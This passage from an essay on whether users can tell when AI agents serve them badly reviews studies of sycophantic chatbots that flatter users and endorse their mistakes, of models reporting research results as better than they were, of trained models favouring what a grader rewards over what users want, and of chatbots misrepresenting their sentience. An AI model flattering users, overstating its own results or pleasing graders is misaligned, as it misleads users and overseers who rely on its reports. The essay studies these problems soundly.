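Anthropic also found that it made little difference whether people told their agents to be friendly or to bargain hard. Once the researchers adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set, the instruction had no detectable effect on what sellers earned, and aggressive buyers paid no less. The point isn't settled, because Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), whom Anthropic cites, found that people's prompts do affect how well their agents negotiate. If Anthropic's result holds more widely, users' instructions have little effect on the price,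 and what matters is the model they get, whose quality they may not be able to judge.

### Users who like being agreed with

Project Deal's participants were content with a weak agent because they couldn't see the weakness. Users may also like an agent because of its flaws. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

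Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

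OpenAI therefore had both the opinion of a few competent judges and a measure of support among users, and it based its decision on the latter. Its account gives no figures, so we cannot tell how strongly users preferred the update or whether they would have tired of it in a month.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, describes two of its controlled experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and then read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In the other, 800 people chatted for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made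 either sycophantic or not.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Another paper, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), describes an experiment in which talking to agreeable models led people to rate themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic.

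Cheng and colleagues have good evidence that agreement wins approval, but weaker evidence that it harmed the participants. Nobody heard the other side of the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one conversation, so they can't tell who later apologised.

A task with a right answer avoids this problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to improve two programs, each with four planted errors. One program predicted people's incomes and the other predicted the quality of wine. The students had help from a sycophantic chatbot on one program and a more candid one on the other. A separate model identified any misconception in each message a student sent, so both chatbots had the same information about the student's mistakes.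 The candid chatbot corrected them and the sycophantic one endorsed them.

With the sycophantic chatbot, the students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following useless advice and ended up with significantly worse programs. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 per cent said they had noticed no difference. This is the clearest case of unnoticed divergence among these experiments, because the chatbots differed in their aim but hardly at all in what they could do, and the researchers could measure the damage. But only 24 students took part, and Bo and colleagues had built the sycophantic chatbot to agree with mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how poorly novices detect such an agent, but not how often they meet one.

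### Do users reject agents that serve them well?

French businessmen turned on their deputies in 1851 while, on one reading of Marx, the deputies were defending them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come close to finding something similar among AI users. They ran four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, one that flattered the user mildly, and one that flattered the user strongly.

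All four versions scored between 53 and 54 per cent on a test of general knowledge. The researchers then asked them factual questions and repeatedly pressed them to accept a wrong answer. The accurate version ended with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent, the mildly flattering one 45 per cent and the strongly flattering one 9 per cent. Since the versions had done equally well without pressure, the difference comes from the priorities in their instructions, not from their knowledge.

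Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard, with one of the four versions. The accurate version scored 3.7 out of 5 for respect, against 4.5 for the strong flatterer, and 3.7 for trust, against 4.3 for the ordinary version. It also scored lowest for satisfaction. People who talked to it became less confident of their opinion in 14 per cent of discussions, compared with 4 per cent for the ordinary version.

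Users, then, gave the lowest marks to the version that was hardest to talk out of a correct answer. But they couldn't benefit from that quality while discussing the four-day week, because that topic has no correct answer to defend. In a second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails with feedback from one of the versions. The accurate version prompted them to add more words, but an AI grader did not find their finished emails any better than the others. So these users disliked an agent's manner, but nobody has shown that it served them better in the conversations they were rating, whereas the businessmen did have a parliament to lose.

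The flatterers also gained nothing over the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain suggest this may be because the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of test questions, it agreed with the user's stated view between 72 and 80 per cent of the time, whereas a neutral model would agree 50 per cent of the time.

The 11 people in Project Deal who ranked the weaker negotiator's run higher are another possible case. They may have overlooked better service or preferred a different set of purchases. To find a real equivalent of 1851, researchers would have to follow users who can drop their agent and independently measure how well it had been serving them.

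### When the agent writes the report

In all these experiments somebody could check the work, because the researchers knew the right answer or had a second agent's results to compare. A user often has only the agent's own report. Legal scholars analyze this problem using the economic theory of principals and agents, in which a principal delegates a task to someone who knows more about it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the theory to an agent whose user tells it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and asks, among other things, what the agent must tell the user along the way. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that sycophancy and deception make the problem worse, because the principal cannot monitor the agent reliably or give it useful feedback.

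In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent one devised by humans, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models reported their results as better than they were.

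Falling short of the human method was either plain error or a result of the task's difficulty. The write-ups are harder to classify. A model may honestly misjudge its own results, as human researchers sometimes do. But honest mistakes should understate the results about as often as they overstate them, and both of these erred in the same direction. Two write-ups are too few to establish a pattern, and they don't reveal the cause. Epoch AI could compare the results with the human method and knew how to measure the gain. A client without that knowledge would have paid a large computing bill for a confident report that they would have struggled to check.

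### Learning to please the grader

How providers train models may explain some of this. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program, another model or a record of what people liked. If an answer scores well without serving the user, training will reward it too.

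OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to this update. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment, and because it made the changes together, we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. If the assessment is right, users' approval helped cause the divergence. Users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up help make the agent more flattering for everyone who uses it, whereas the peasants' votes kept Bonaparte in power without making him a worse ruler.

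It is normally hard to tell whether a trained model aims to help the user or to please the grader, because a good grader rewards help and both aims lead to the same answers. To separate the two aims, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, July 2026). They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Versions from later in training more often chose the behavior they believed the grader would reward.

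This is better evidence about a cause than the GPT-4o episode, because the researchers could compare the same model at different stages. But it concerns one run of a model that others had surpassed by late 2026, and the run left out the safety training that a provider would normally add before release. Højmark and colleagues also had to create the conflict between grader and user, so their work doesn't show how often the two conflict in ordinary use.

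They are most likely to conflict where the grader can't judge the work either. Suppose a provider trains an insurance-buying agent with a grader that sees the price and the summary but has no information about the pipes. The £300 policy with a cheerful note about the £40 saving would score well for both houses. The household with the old pipe would probably give it a thumbs-up too.

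## Is the user's problem lack of expertise or lack of organisation?

The household with the old pipe doesn't know how insurance works, and it sees only its own policy, claims and pipes. People who worry about AI agents usually think of the first problem, whereas Marx traced the peasants' weakness mainly to their isolation. A broker could help with the household's lack of expertise, but the household would need other people's records to overcome its isolation.

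### A two per cent overcharge

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two problems. An agent buys household goods and pays on average 2 per cent more than it should, perhaps because its provider earns commission from certain shops. Prices also vary between purchases for harmless reasons, such as sales and delivery dates, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If a user averages *n* purchases, these differences partly cancel out, leaving a typical error (the standard error) of 20/√*n* per cent. As a rule of thumb, an overpayment is worth taking seriously only if it is at least twice the standard error.

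| Who compares records | Purchases | Standard error | Overpayment, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 50 | 2.8% | 0.7 |
| Eight users | 400 | 1% | 2 |
| 32 users | 1,600 | 0.5% | 4 |
| 10,000 users | 500,000 | 0.03% | 71 |

A user with 50 purchases is unlikely to detect the problem from her own records. She would need about 400 purchases for it to reach two standard errors, and even then she would have only an even chance of detecting it. Ten thousand users who pooled their records would almost certainly detect it.

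More expertise wouldn't help the single user, because an economist with the same 50 receipts wouldn't detect the overcharge either. But a fairly small organisation of 32 households would catch it roughly 98 times in 100.

Pooling can even make up for some ignorance. Suppose 10,000 households, each with a 1 in 200 risk of a slow leak, all have the £300 policy. Together they save £400,000 a year compared with the £340 policy, but about 50 of them have a leak, and the repairs cost £600,000. If somebody collects the repair bills, the households can see that they are £200,000 worse off as a group, even if none of them understands the exclusion.

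### The same groceries at the same moment

In September 2025 American shoppers did something like this to Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. Instacart offered stores AI software for experimenting with prices, though no AI agent was buying for the shoppers. Instacart said on its website that shoppers didn't know they were in an experiment and that each saw only negligible price changes.

In *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative describes a price test it ran with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. The 437 volunteers, who met mostly by video call, put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their carts at the same time and took screenshots. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. Basket totals varied by about 7 per cent on average. At one Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34,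 $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8 per cent of the shoppers saw the lowest total.

Comparing the same item at the same moment removes most of the harmless variation that makes the invented example hard. Two shoppers side by side are enough to reveal a difference, and a few dozen can show a pattern. Volunteers who plan a comparison can therefore learn more than a much larger group that hands over old receipts.

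The comparison still took a lot of work. Each online test took an hour, and the researchers could use only 193 of the 437 submissions. Some volunteers wouldn't open an account, and others sent in the wrong size of Cheerios.

The test established that prices differed, but not why. Instacart complained in reply that press coverage had confused simple price tests with surveillance pricing, which uses personal data. The volunteers' results fit that reply, since age, race, gender and income didn't explain who paid more. They also weaken Groundwork Collaborative's estimate that the differences could cost a family $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting prices at the high end, which is unlikely if the prices are random.

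Fortune (2025) reported on 22 December that Instacart was ending the programme. So a few hundred organised customers with no special knowledge of pricing helped stop a practice that none of them could have detected alone.

### When more records don't help

The calculation assumed that somebody knew what the agent should have paid. If the reference price is 2 per cent too high, pooling records will not reveal the overcharge, however many people take part. Reference prices can easily mislead. Every Instacart shopper in the Seattle test could buy a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price on the screen was $5.93 for some and $6.69 for others, so the saving appeared to be either 33 or 40 per cent.

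Another AI agent may be no better as a reference. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models made a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37 per cent of them. Only Claude Opus never bought it. A user who checked her agent's choice against another model's could easily have found that the two agreed on the fake deal. Similarly, if every agent overpays by 2 per cent, comparing them won't reveal the overpayment.

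Records are also useless when nobody ever learns what the user needed. A family finds out that its smoke alarm is slow only if there is a fire, and perhaps not even then. Morgan's *AI told us to buy these 8 products* describes an older test in which the British consumer organisation Which? asked the free version of ChatGPT for product recommendations and compared them with its own laboratory results. Fewer than half of the searches it analysed produced a good set of products. ChatGPT recommended a smoke alarm that had been slow to detect wood and plastic fires, and a child car seat that had done badly in a frontal crash test. If ten thousand parents had pooled their ratings of the seat, they would have learned very little about its safety, because hardly any of them would have crashed.

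Which? also tested six AI tools in September 2025, as Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes. Its experts marked 228 answers to 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. One question asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance" (an ISA is a British tax-free savings account), although the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the mistake. ChatGPT had the second-lowest score of the six, yet almost half of the AI users in a Which? survey used it. Judging the tools by how many people used them would therefore have made ChatGPT look like one of the better ones.

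In these cases users did lack expertise. But few households could pay for a crash test, while Which? can because many people support it. So some of what looks like ignorance in a single user is also a lack of organisation. The organisation that does the checking can also have its own interests. Which?, for example, earns commission when readers buy through its links to retailers. For other tasks, neither expertise nor organisation is a remedy, because no laboratory can establish how an agent should have voted on Margaret's behalf.

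### Alone with the same model

Marx thought that small plots isolated the peasants and also made the countryside so uniform that it allowed "uniform action from a supreme center" on all of it. Users of AI agents are in a similar position in one respect, because they hold separate, private conversations with the same few models, and a provider can change a model for all its users in a day.

In another respect users are much better off than the peasants, because they can compare notes with strangers on the internet, while bad roads made it hard for peasants to meet. But people mostly compare what they have already noticed. Someone whose agent bought an absurd fake bargain can post about it, but users who don't notice a 2 per cent overcharge have nothing to post. Public databases of AI incidents have the same gap, since somebody must notice a harm before reporting it.

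Users can learn from comparing their conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support community for such users. Participants often believed that their own chatbot was unique and conscious, yet all 19 had received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Someone who takes such a message as a sign of a special bond might think differently after seeing similar messages in the other 18 people's conversations, even without knowing how language models work.

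*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) then used the pooled conversations to test newer models, replaying 589 stretches of them and recording what each model said next. In the original conversations, which were mostly with GPT-4o, 86 per cent of the replies showed the delusion-related behaviours that the researchers were looking for. GPT-5.4 showed them in 16 per cent. Much of that drop comes from the selection of especially harmful passages. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, it showed the behaviours in only 50 per cent of its replies, so the fall from 50 to 16 per cent is the fairer measure of progress.

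Nineteen volunteers can't show how common such harm is, because they chose to come forward and nobody collected the conversations of similar users who came to no harm. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses a larger donation of 553 conversations with companion chatbots, but keeps only 145 after removing role-play and very short exchanges. Conversations are also much harder to share than grocery prices. Eight people removed identifying details from the *DelusionEval* passages by hand, and the researchers didn't release the longer versions because they couldn't reliably anonymise them.

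Other people already have large pools of users' conversations. Providers can look across them, and *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays people to do so. A company called Aiso holds conversations that users have agreed to license, and *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026) puts the accessible part of its collection at about 725,000 records. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), whose author founded Aiso, discloses that the company uses such data to help brands become more visible in AI answers. Sellers can therefore learn from what thousands of buyers told their chatbots, while each buyer knows only her own conversation.

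### Testing without the users

One person can also simulate many users, which was never possible with peasants. Manic's nine models made thousands of shopping trips without any customers having to organise. If an agent overpays for everybody, a researcher who sends it shopping 1,600 times will find out as surely as 32 households would.

This works less well if the agent treats people differently. Researchers usually run large tests through an API, a connection that lets their software query the model directly. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) points out that such tests may miss behaviour that depends on a user's account memory, cookies or browsing. Testing through the ordinary website is more realistic, but bot detection, usage limits and the provider's terms of service restrict it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) automated the websites, with a limit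 of 150 queries every three hours, and warned that others might face legal obstacles if they tried the same.

The terms also hinder other kinds of checking. *Silent Updates* (2026) finds that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking. Of the six, only Cohere clearly forbids it. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ban the use of their models to build competing products, in language that could plausibly cover a benchmark. A careful university lawyer might refuse to approve one, even if the provider would never have objected. Some providers run access programmes for researchers, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that they grant access project by project, and that the commercial ones don't disclose which results they let researchers publish. A researcher who hopes to renew her access therefore has some reason to soften any criticism in her results.

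These restrictions mostly hinder the people who could do the checking for users. They aren't aimed at households that compare receipts, and Moore and colleagues' volunteers could hand over their own conversations.

European law may give researchers another way to get data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, and from January 2027 vetted researchers will be able to request internal data to study risks to society. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, and that it is still unclear how far the rules cover the chat function, which is what most people use. Other researchers gain a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but this helps much less with studying private conversations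 than it would with studying posts on a social network.

### Buyers, sellers and the price of a ruby

Even if users had all this data, they wouldn't necessarily want the same thing done about it. Marx thought the small-holding peasants shared a material interest that set them against other classes. The users of an AI agent include landlords and tenants, employers and job-seekers, and buyers and sellers in the same sale. This difference is the main reason not to treat users as a modern version of Marx's peasants.

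In Anthropic's office market, the stronger model sold a laboratory-grown ruby for $65 in one run, and the weaker model sold it for $35 in another. The seller's extra $30 came from the buyer. Anthropic could estimate the stronger model's average advantage because 161 items sold at least twice across the four runs. If the participants had pooled their own results, they could have discovered the same thing, but they wouldn't have had a common complaint, because each would simply have wanted the stronger agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also finds that users of weaker agents can lose significant sums to users of stronger ones. If everybody then bought the strongest agent, most of the advantage would cancel out, and the provider would still collect the higher fee.

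A hidden commission is different, because all the agent's customers lose by it. The Instacart tests fall in between. The 8 per cent of Seattle shoppers who saw the lowest total may have paid more once everybody got the same price. But if Instacart assigned prices at random, as it said, nobody could count on seeing the lowest total again, so even those shoppers had a reason to want the tests to stop.

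Users can therefore organise around particular grievances without being a class. Landlords and tenants can both belong to the consumer group Which?, and both would like to know whether their agent takes commission. But Marx's idea of a single interest that people would pursue together if they could meet does not carry over to users.

The grievances users do share may also be too small to bring them together. In the invented example, a user who spends £5,000 a year through the agent loses about £100 to the overcharge. Ten thousand such users lose about £1 million in total, but each could skip an hour-long video call and still benefit from the others' checking. A peasant who owed a forest fine had a stronger reason to attend the meeting.

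## Does a model of a person's views amount to speaking for that person?

A household that can't spare an hour for a meeting about overcharging could send its AI agent, which could attend a hundred such meetings in an evening. Researchers have proposed something similar for politics, with an agent that speaks or votes for each citizen. Such an agent first builds a model of the person's views from an interview, a questionnaire or old messages, and then acts on that model in the person's name.

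English uses "represent" both for modeling a person's views and for speaking on that person's behalf. German has a separate verb for each, and the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak built a famous argument on the difference. She was writing about Marx's peasants and colonial India, but the distinction is useful for AI because a system can be good at one and bad at the other.

### A proxy and a portrait

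Spivak's *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988) starts from a conversation between the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze. Deleuze said that there was no more representation, only action. Foucault held that the masses understand their own situation far better than intellectuals do and express that understanding very well. Both meant to be modest, because they thought intellectuals should stop speaking on behalf of workers and prisoners.

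Spivak thinks this modesty hides the philosopher's own role. A philosopher who refuses to speak for prisoners may still tell readers what prisoners know and want. He decides which prisoners to mention and how to interpret their words. If readers take the result for the prisoners' own voice, they overlook his part in composing it, and he becomes, in her word, "transparent".

When Marx writes that the peasants "cannot represent themselves", he uses the verb *vertreten*, which means to stand in for someone, as a lawyer or a deputy does. *Darstellen* means to depict, as a painter or an actor does. Spivak sums up the contrast as "a proxy and a portrait". Marx's peasants needed a proxy, and Bonaparte could be one whether or not he resembled or understood them.

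But a portrait helped him to get the position. An observer could describe the peasants as a class, but they had no name of their own in which to act, so the name Napoleon served instead. People associated that name with an image of the peasants as the emperor's people, which made it seem natural for another Napoleon to rule them. Pedlars also sold his picture in the villages in 1848. In Spivak's reading, the portrait hides the fact that somebody had to choose a proxy, and readers can notice this only if they distinguish the two senses.

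Edward Said had already used Marx's sentence as an epigraph to *Orientalism* (1978), his study of how European scholars, writers and officials described the East. The sentence is about someone who acts for others, while the book is mostly about descriptions. Said had some reason to borrow it, since describing colonised people as unable to govern themselves helped to justify ruling them. Still, his epigraph shows how easily the English word "represent" shifts between acting for people and describing them.

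Spivak's essay then moves to India and to people she calls subaltern, the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for groups at the bottom of society. The British officials who abolished widow-burning described the widows as victims in need of protection, while defenders of the custom said the women had freely chosen to die. Each side supported its claim to act for the widows with a description that no widow had provided.

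Spivak's last example is Bhuvaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926. Bhaduri belonged to a group fighting for independence, which had entrusted her with an assassination she could not carry out. She expected people to blame a secret love affair, so she took care to leave evidence that she was not pregnant. Decades later, a colleague of Spivak's asked Bhaduri's nieces about the death, and they said it had been a case of illicit love. Spivak concludes that "the subaltern cannot speak", since Bhaduri had tried to say something and her own family had not understood it.

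### Objections to Spivak, and to borrowing from her

Marx's word choice is less consistent than Spivak's argument suggests. The peasant passage uses *vertreten*, but she takes her main example of *darstellen* from *Capital*, where Marx discusses how the value of goods shows itself in exchange. In an article she quotes earlier, Marx uses a third word, *Repräsentanten*, for a party's official representatives. Balsa, as an earlier section described, finds three senses of "represent" in the *Brumaire* alone. So Marx may not have been making any point with his choice of verb. This weakens Spivak's claim about Marx, but the difference between a proxy and a portrait doesn't depend on whether he noticed it.

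Others object more broadly to how postcolonial theorists have used Marx. *Marxism, postcolonialism, and The Eighteenth Brumaire* (2002) traces their approach to French poststructuralism and to the hope of removing Hegel from Marx and making the rest part of a critique of signs. The literary scholar David Lloyd thinks that Spivak's essay covers only part of the system of representation in which intellectuals work, and therefore leaves readers with "ethical distress" instead of an understanding of their own position. Lloyd also discusses a harsher critic, Victor Li, who argues that theorists like Spivak need the subaltern to stay silent or die, because a subaltern who answered back would spoil the theory.

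Li's complaint has some force, because Spivak's claim comes close to being true by definition. In a later essay that Lloyd quotes, she says that people who had "burst their bonds into resistance", Bhaduri among them, were to that extent not subaltern. On that definition, the peasants who took up arms in December 1851 cannot count as evidence against her. Spivak describes the famous sentence more modestly in *A Critique of Postcolonial Reason* (1999). She says she wrote it in despair that Bhaduri's attempt had failed within fifty years, among the women of her own family. She adds that she was not blaming the colonial authorities for this failure, as the critic Abena Busia had supposed.

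Users of AI agents are not subaltern in Spivak's sense. They have a device, an account and a language that the agent can process, and most of them can complain in public if the agent misrepresents them. Spivak has also said that nobody can announce "I am a subaltern" in any language, whereas users routinely describe their own position. She criticised Foucault for listing women, prisoners, conscripts, hospital patients and homosexuals as allies in one struggle without asking how differently they were placed. Adding people who use a shopping agent to that list would be a much worse error of the same kind.

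The distinction between modelling a person's views and speaking for that person does carry over to AI agents. An agent with a perfect model of a household could imitate it exactly and still buy the wrong insurance policy, because the household would have made the same mistake. A solicitor may know little about a client's views on most things and still represent her well in court. She appointed him, told him what she wanted, and can dismiss him.

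### A twin for every citizen

In 2018 César Hidalgo proposed what he called augmented democracy, in which software agents would let citizens take part in politics more often and in more detail than elections allow. Many researchers call such an agent a digital twin, an engineering term for a computer model of a particular object. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on the idea, examines whether twins can predict people's views on policy proposals they haven't yet evaluated. It also builds agents for Swiss members of parliament from their legislative records.

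These tests measure how accurately a twin predicts a person's answers. Even if it predicts nearly all the answers she would give today, she may not want it to vote for her, and she might change some of those answers after talking for ten minutes with someone who disagreed.

Other proposals would make the agent a proxy. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would give every citizen an agent that reads every bill and votes on it. The owner could decide how much freedom the agent has and step in whenever she liked. Lavi compares this with hiring a lawyer, and says the aim is not to create political clones of people. But the owner couldn't give instructions on every bill, so the agent's training would still have to reflect her opinions and ethical intuitions, and most of the time it would depend on a model of her views.

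Lavi takes several objections seriously, including that someone could manipulate thousands of agents at once by planting false information where they look for news, and that an agent that records its owner's politics threatens the secret ballot. On secrecy, Lavi replies that people care less about privacy than they used to, and that they may not need political anonymity once power is widely shared. This reply is weak, because the people who most need a secret ballot are surely those who can't count on power being shared.

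Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) give a more exact account of a good proxy in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They argue that the group's decision should come out the same when an agent replaces a person, even if the agent uses different words. Their measure uses a rule *τ* for turning what people say into a decision, and a way *Q* of valuing decisions. For each *τ* and *Q*, they compare the average value of *Q* when the people take part with its average value when agents replace some or all of them. The largest difference, over every *τ* and *Q* under consideration, measures how badly the agents represent the people.

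This standard lets an agent differ from its owner in style, which seems right. But it can also accept an agent that says the opposite of what its owner thinks. Suppose four people in a group of five support a plan and the fifth opposes it. Under majority rule the plan passes even if the fifth person's agent votes for it, so by this standard the agent has represented her perfectly. Jarrett and colleagues guard against this by taking the worst case over a range of rules. If the range includes a rule that requires unanimity, the agent fails. So the standard protects dissenters only if somebody has chosen the rules with dissenters in mind.

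Jarrett and colleagues trained AI agents to write people's criticisms of draft consensus statements. Groups of three to five people in Britain had written opinions on a political question, an AI mediator had drafted a consensus statement, and each person had criticised the draft before the mediator revised it. One participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained agent wrote that it agreed with the draft, which captured "the nuances of the issue well". The larger one wrote that the tax shouldn't be so severe that people left the country.

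A model predicted that participants would approve of the final statements about as much with trained agents as before, but the researchers did not ask the participants themselves. When the researchers replaced just one person's criticism, it made little difference which agent wrote it, they suspect because the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms. If they are right, a lone dissenter's agent could have written nearly anything without much effect on the final statement. Jarrett and colleagues say their agents are for simulating decisions, and they do not advocate using them in place of accountable humans.

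The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, wants agents to act for people. It proposes a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent would pass if its owner couldn't tell its choices from her own. Its first, less demanding tests give a model a demographic profile and compare its predictions with survey answers from people who fit that profile. An agent could do very well on these tests and still misjudge its owner if she disagrees with most people of her age and income.

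### Thirty-six agents begin the same way

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of this kind that was opened to the public. A user's agent interviews her and keeps notes, called its memory. At intervals she sets, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the consensus statements other agents have proposed, and may add one of its own. The platform then compares the statements in pairs across all the rankings and picks a winner. By May 2026, it had held 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

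A user can also send her agent to a particular debate, and the agent first interviews her on the topic. Low and colleagues used these cases as a comparison. They measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

| How the agent wrote the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its notes, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| From its notes, on an agent the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
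| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without their users began with the phrase "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had substantial notes on the people they spoke for. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more like everyone else's.

Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. The agents that users ran elsewhere presumably relied on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as alike, so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model. This fits the experiment with Maria and Margaret, in which AI trustees moved people's votes towards the models' defaults.

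The evidence is only suggestive. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who complete an interview on a topic may already have more unusual views about it. Two opinions can also open with the same phrase and disagree in the next sentence. The scores measure how similar the texts are, and nobody asked the users whether the texts matched their beliefs.

Some sameness among agents would matter a great deal if they voted. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) discusses what would happen to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century argument for trusting majorities. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority of a large group is almost always right. With 1,001 voters, each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

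Now suppose that 100 of these voters leave the decision to agents that all run on one model, which is also right 55 per cent of the time but gives all 100 the same answer. The majority is then right only about 72 per cent of the time. With 200 such voters the figure falls to 55 per cent, no better than a single voter, because the other 801 can hardly ever outvote them when the model is wrong. So a fifth of the electorate can decide the result without anyone planning it.

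Real agents wouldn't agree on everything, and many political questions have no right answer for a majority to find. On those questions, similarity among agents does a different kind of harm, because the vote is supposed to record what people want. A government that consulted a million agents might get answers that came mainly from three or four models, and the number of agents would make the consultation look far broader than it was.

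### Eight users out of ninety-one

Habermolt's users can edit an opinion their agent has submitted, ask the agent to rewrite it or withdraw it, and the platform recalculates the result straight away. Yet of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

The other 83 may have been content, or they may never have looked. Low and colleagues can't tell which, and most of the debates took place without the users present, and possibly without their knowledge. The platform still counts each agent's opinion as its user's. When someone proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent next takes part, so for a time the consensus rests partly on rankings that neither the user nor her agent has made.

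A correction usually updates the agent's notes, which changes what the agent writes in future but not what it has already written. If the agent has made the same mistake in twenty earlier debates, the user has to find and fix each one herself. The platform also doesn't record whether she is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind, so the record doesn't show whether the agent misrepresented her or the old opinion was accurate when the agent wrote it.

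Every week the platform emails each user about the recent action most likely to have misrepresented her. Another model chooses that action by comparing what the agent did with the agent's notes. This can catch an agent that ignores its notes, but not notes that were wrong in the first place, so the user is left to check those. In Spivak's terms, the agent is the proxy and its notes are the portrait.

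The researchers' test of the platform's consensus statements has the same weakness. They compared ten ways of writing a statement, and two AI judges used the agents' notes and opinions to decide how well each statement represented the participants. The platform's own method did best overall. But if an agent had misunderstood its user, a statement that repeated the misunderstanding would have scored well. The judges also disagreed about one method, which prompted a single model to write something specific. One judge preferred its statements to an ordinary summary 26 per cent of the time, and the other 87 per cent.

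### Whose agent carries the argument

Agents that all say the same thing would at least have equal influence, but when they argue for different things, some seem to get their way more than others. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, began with 1,000 simulated discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents. Models played both the citizens and the agents that spoke for them. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed, so the researchers needed a task that would force the agents to disagree.

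In 5,947 further simulations, agents had to divide a whole fund among four priorities. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers compared the final budget with the one its persona (the simulated citizen) had wanted. If the persona wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

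Agents gained influence when their personas included instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state their preferences in numbers. Reporting those numbers honestly worked better than exaggerating them. Agents that spoke later in a round also did better. Telling an agent to rely on logic rather than personal stories made no detectable difference.

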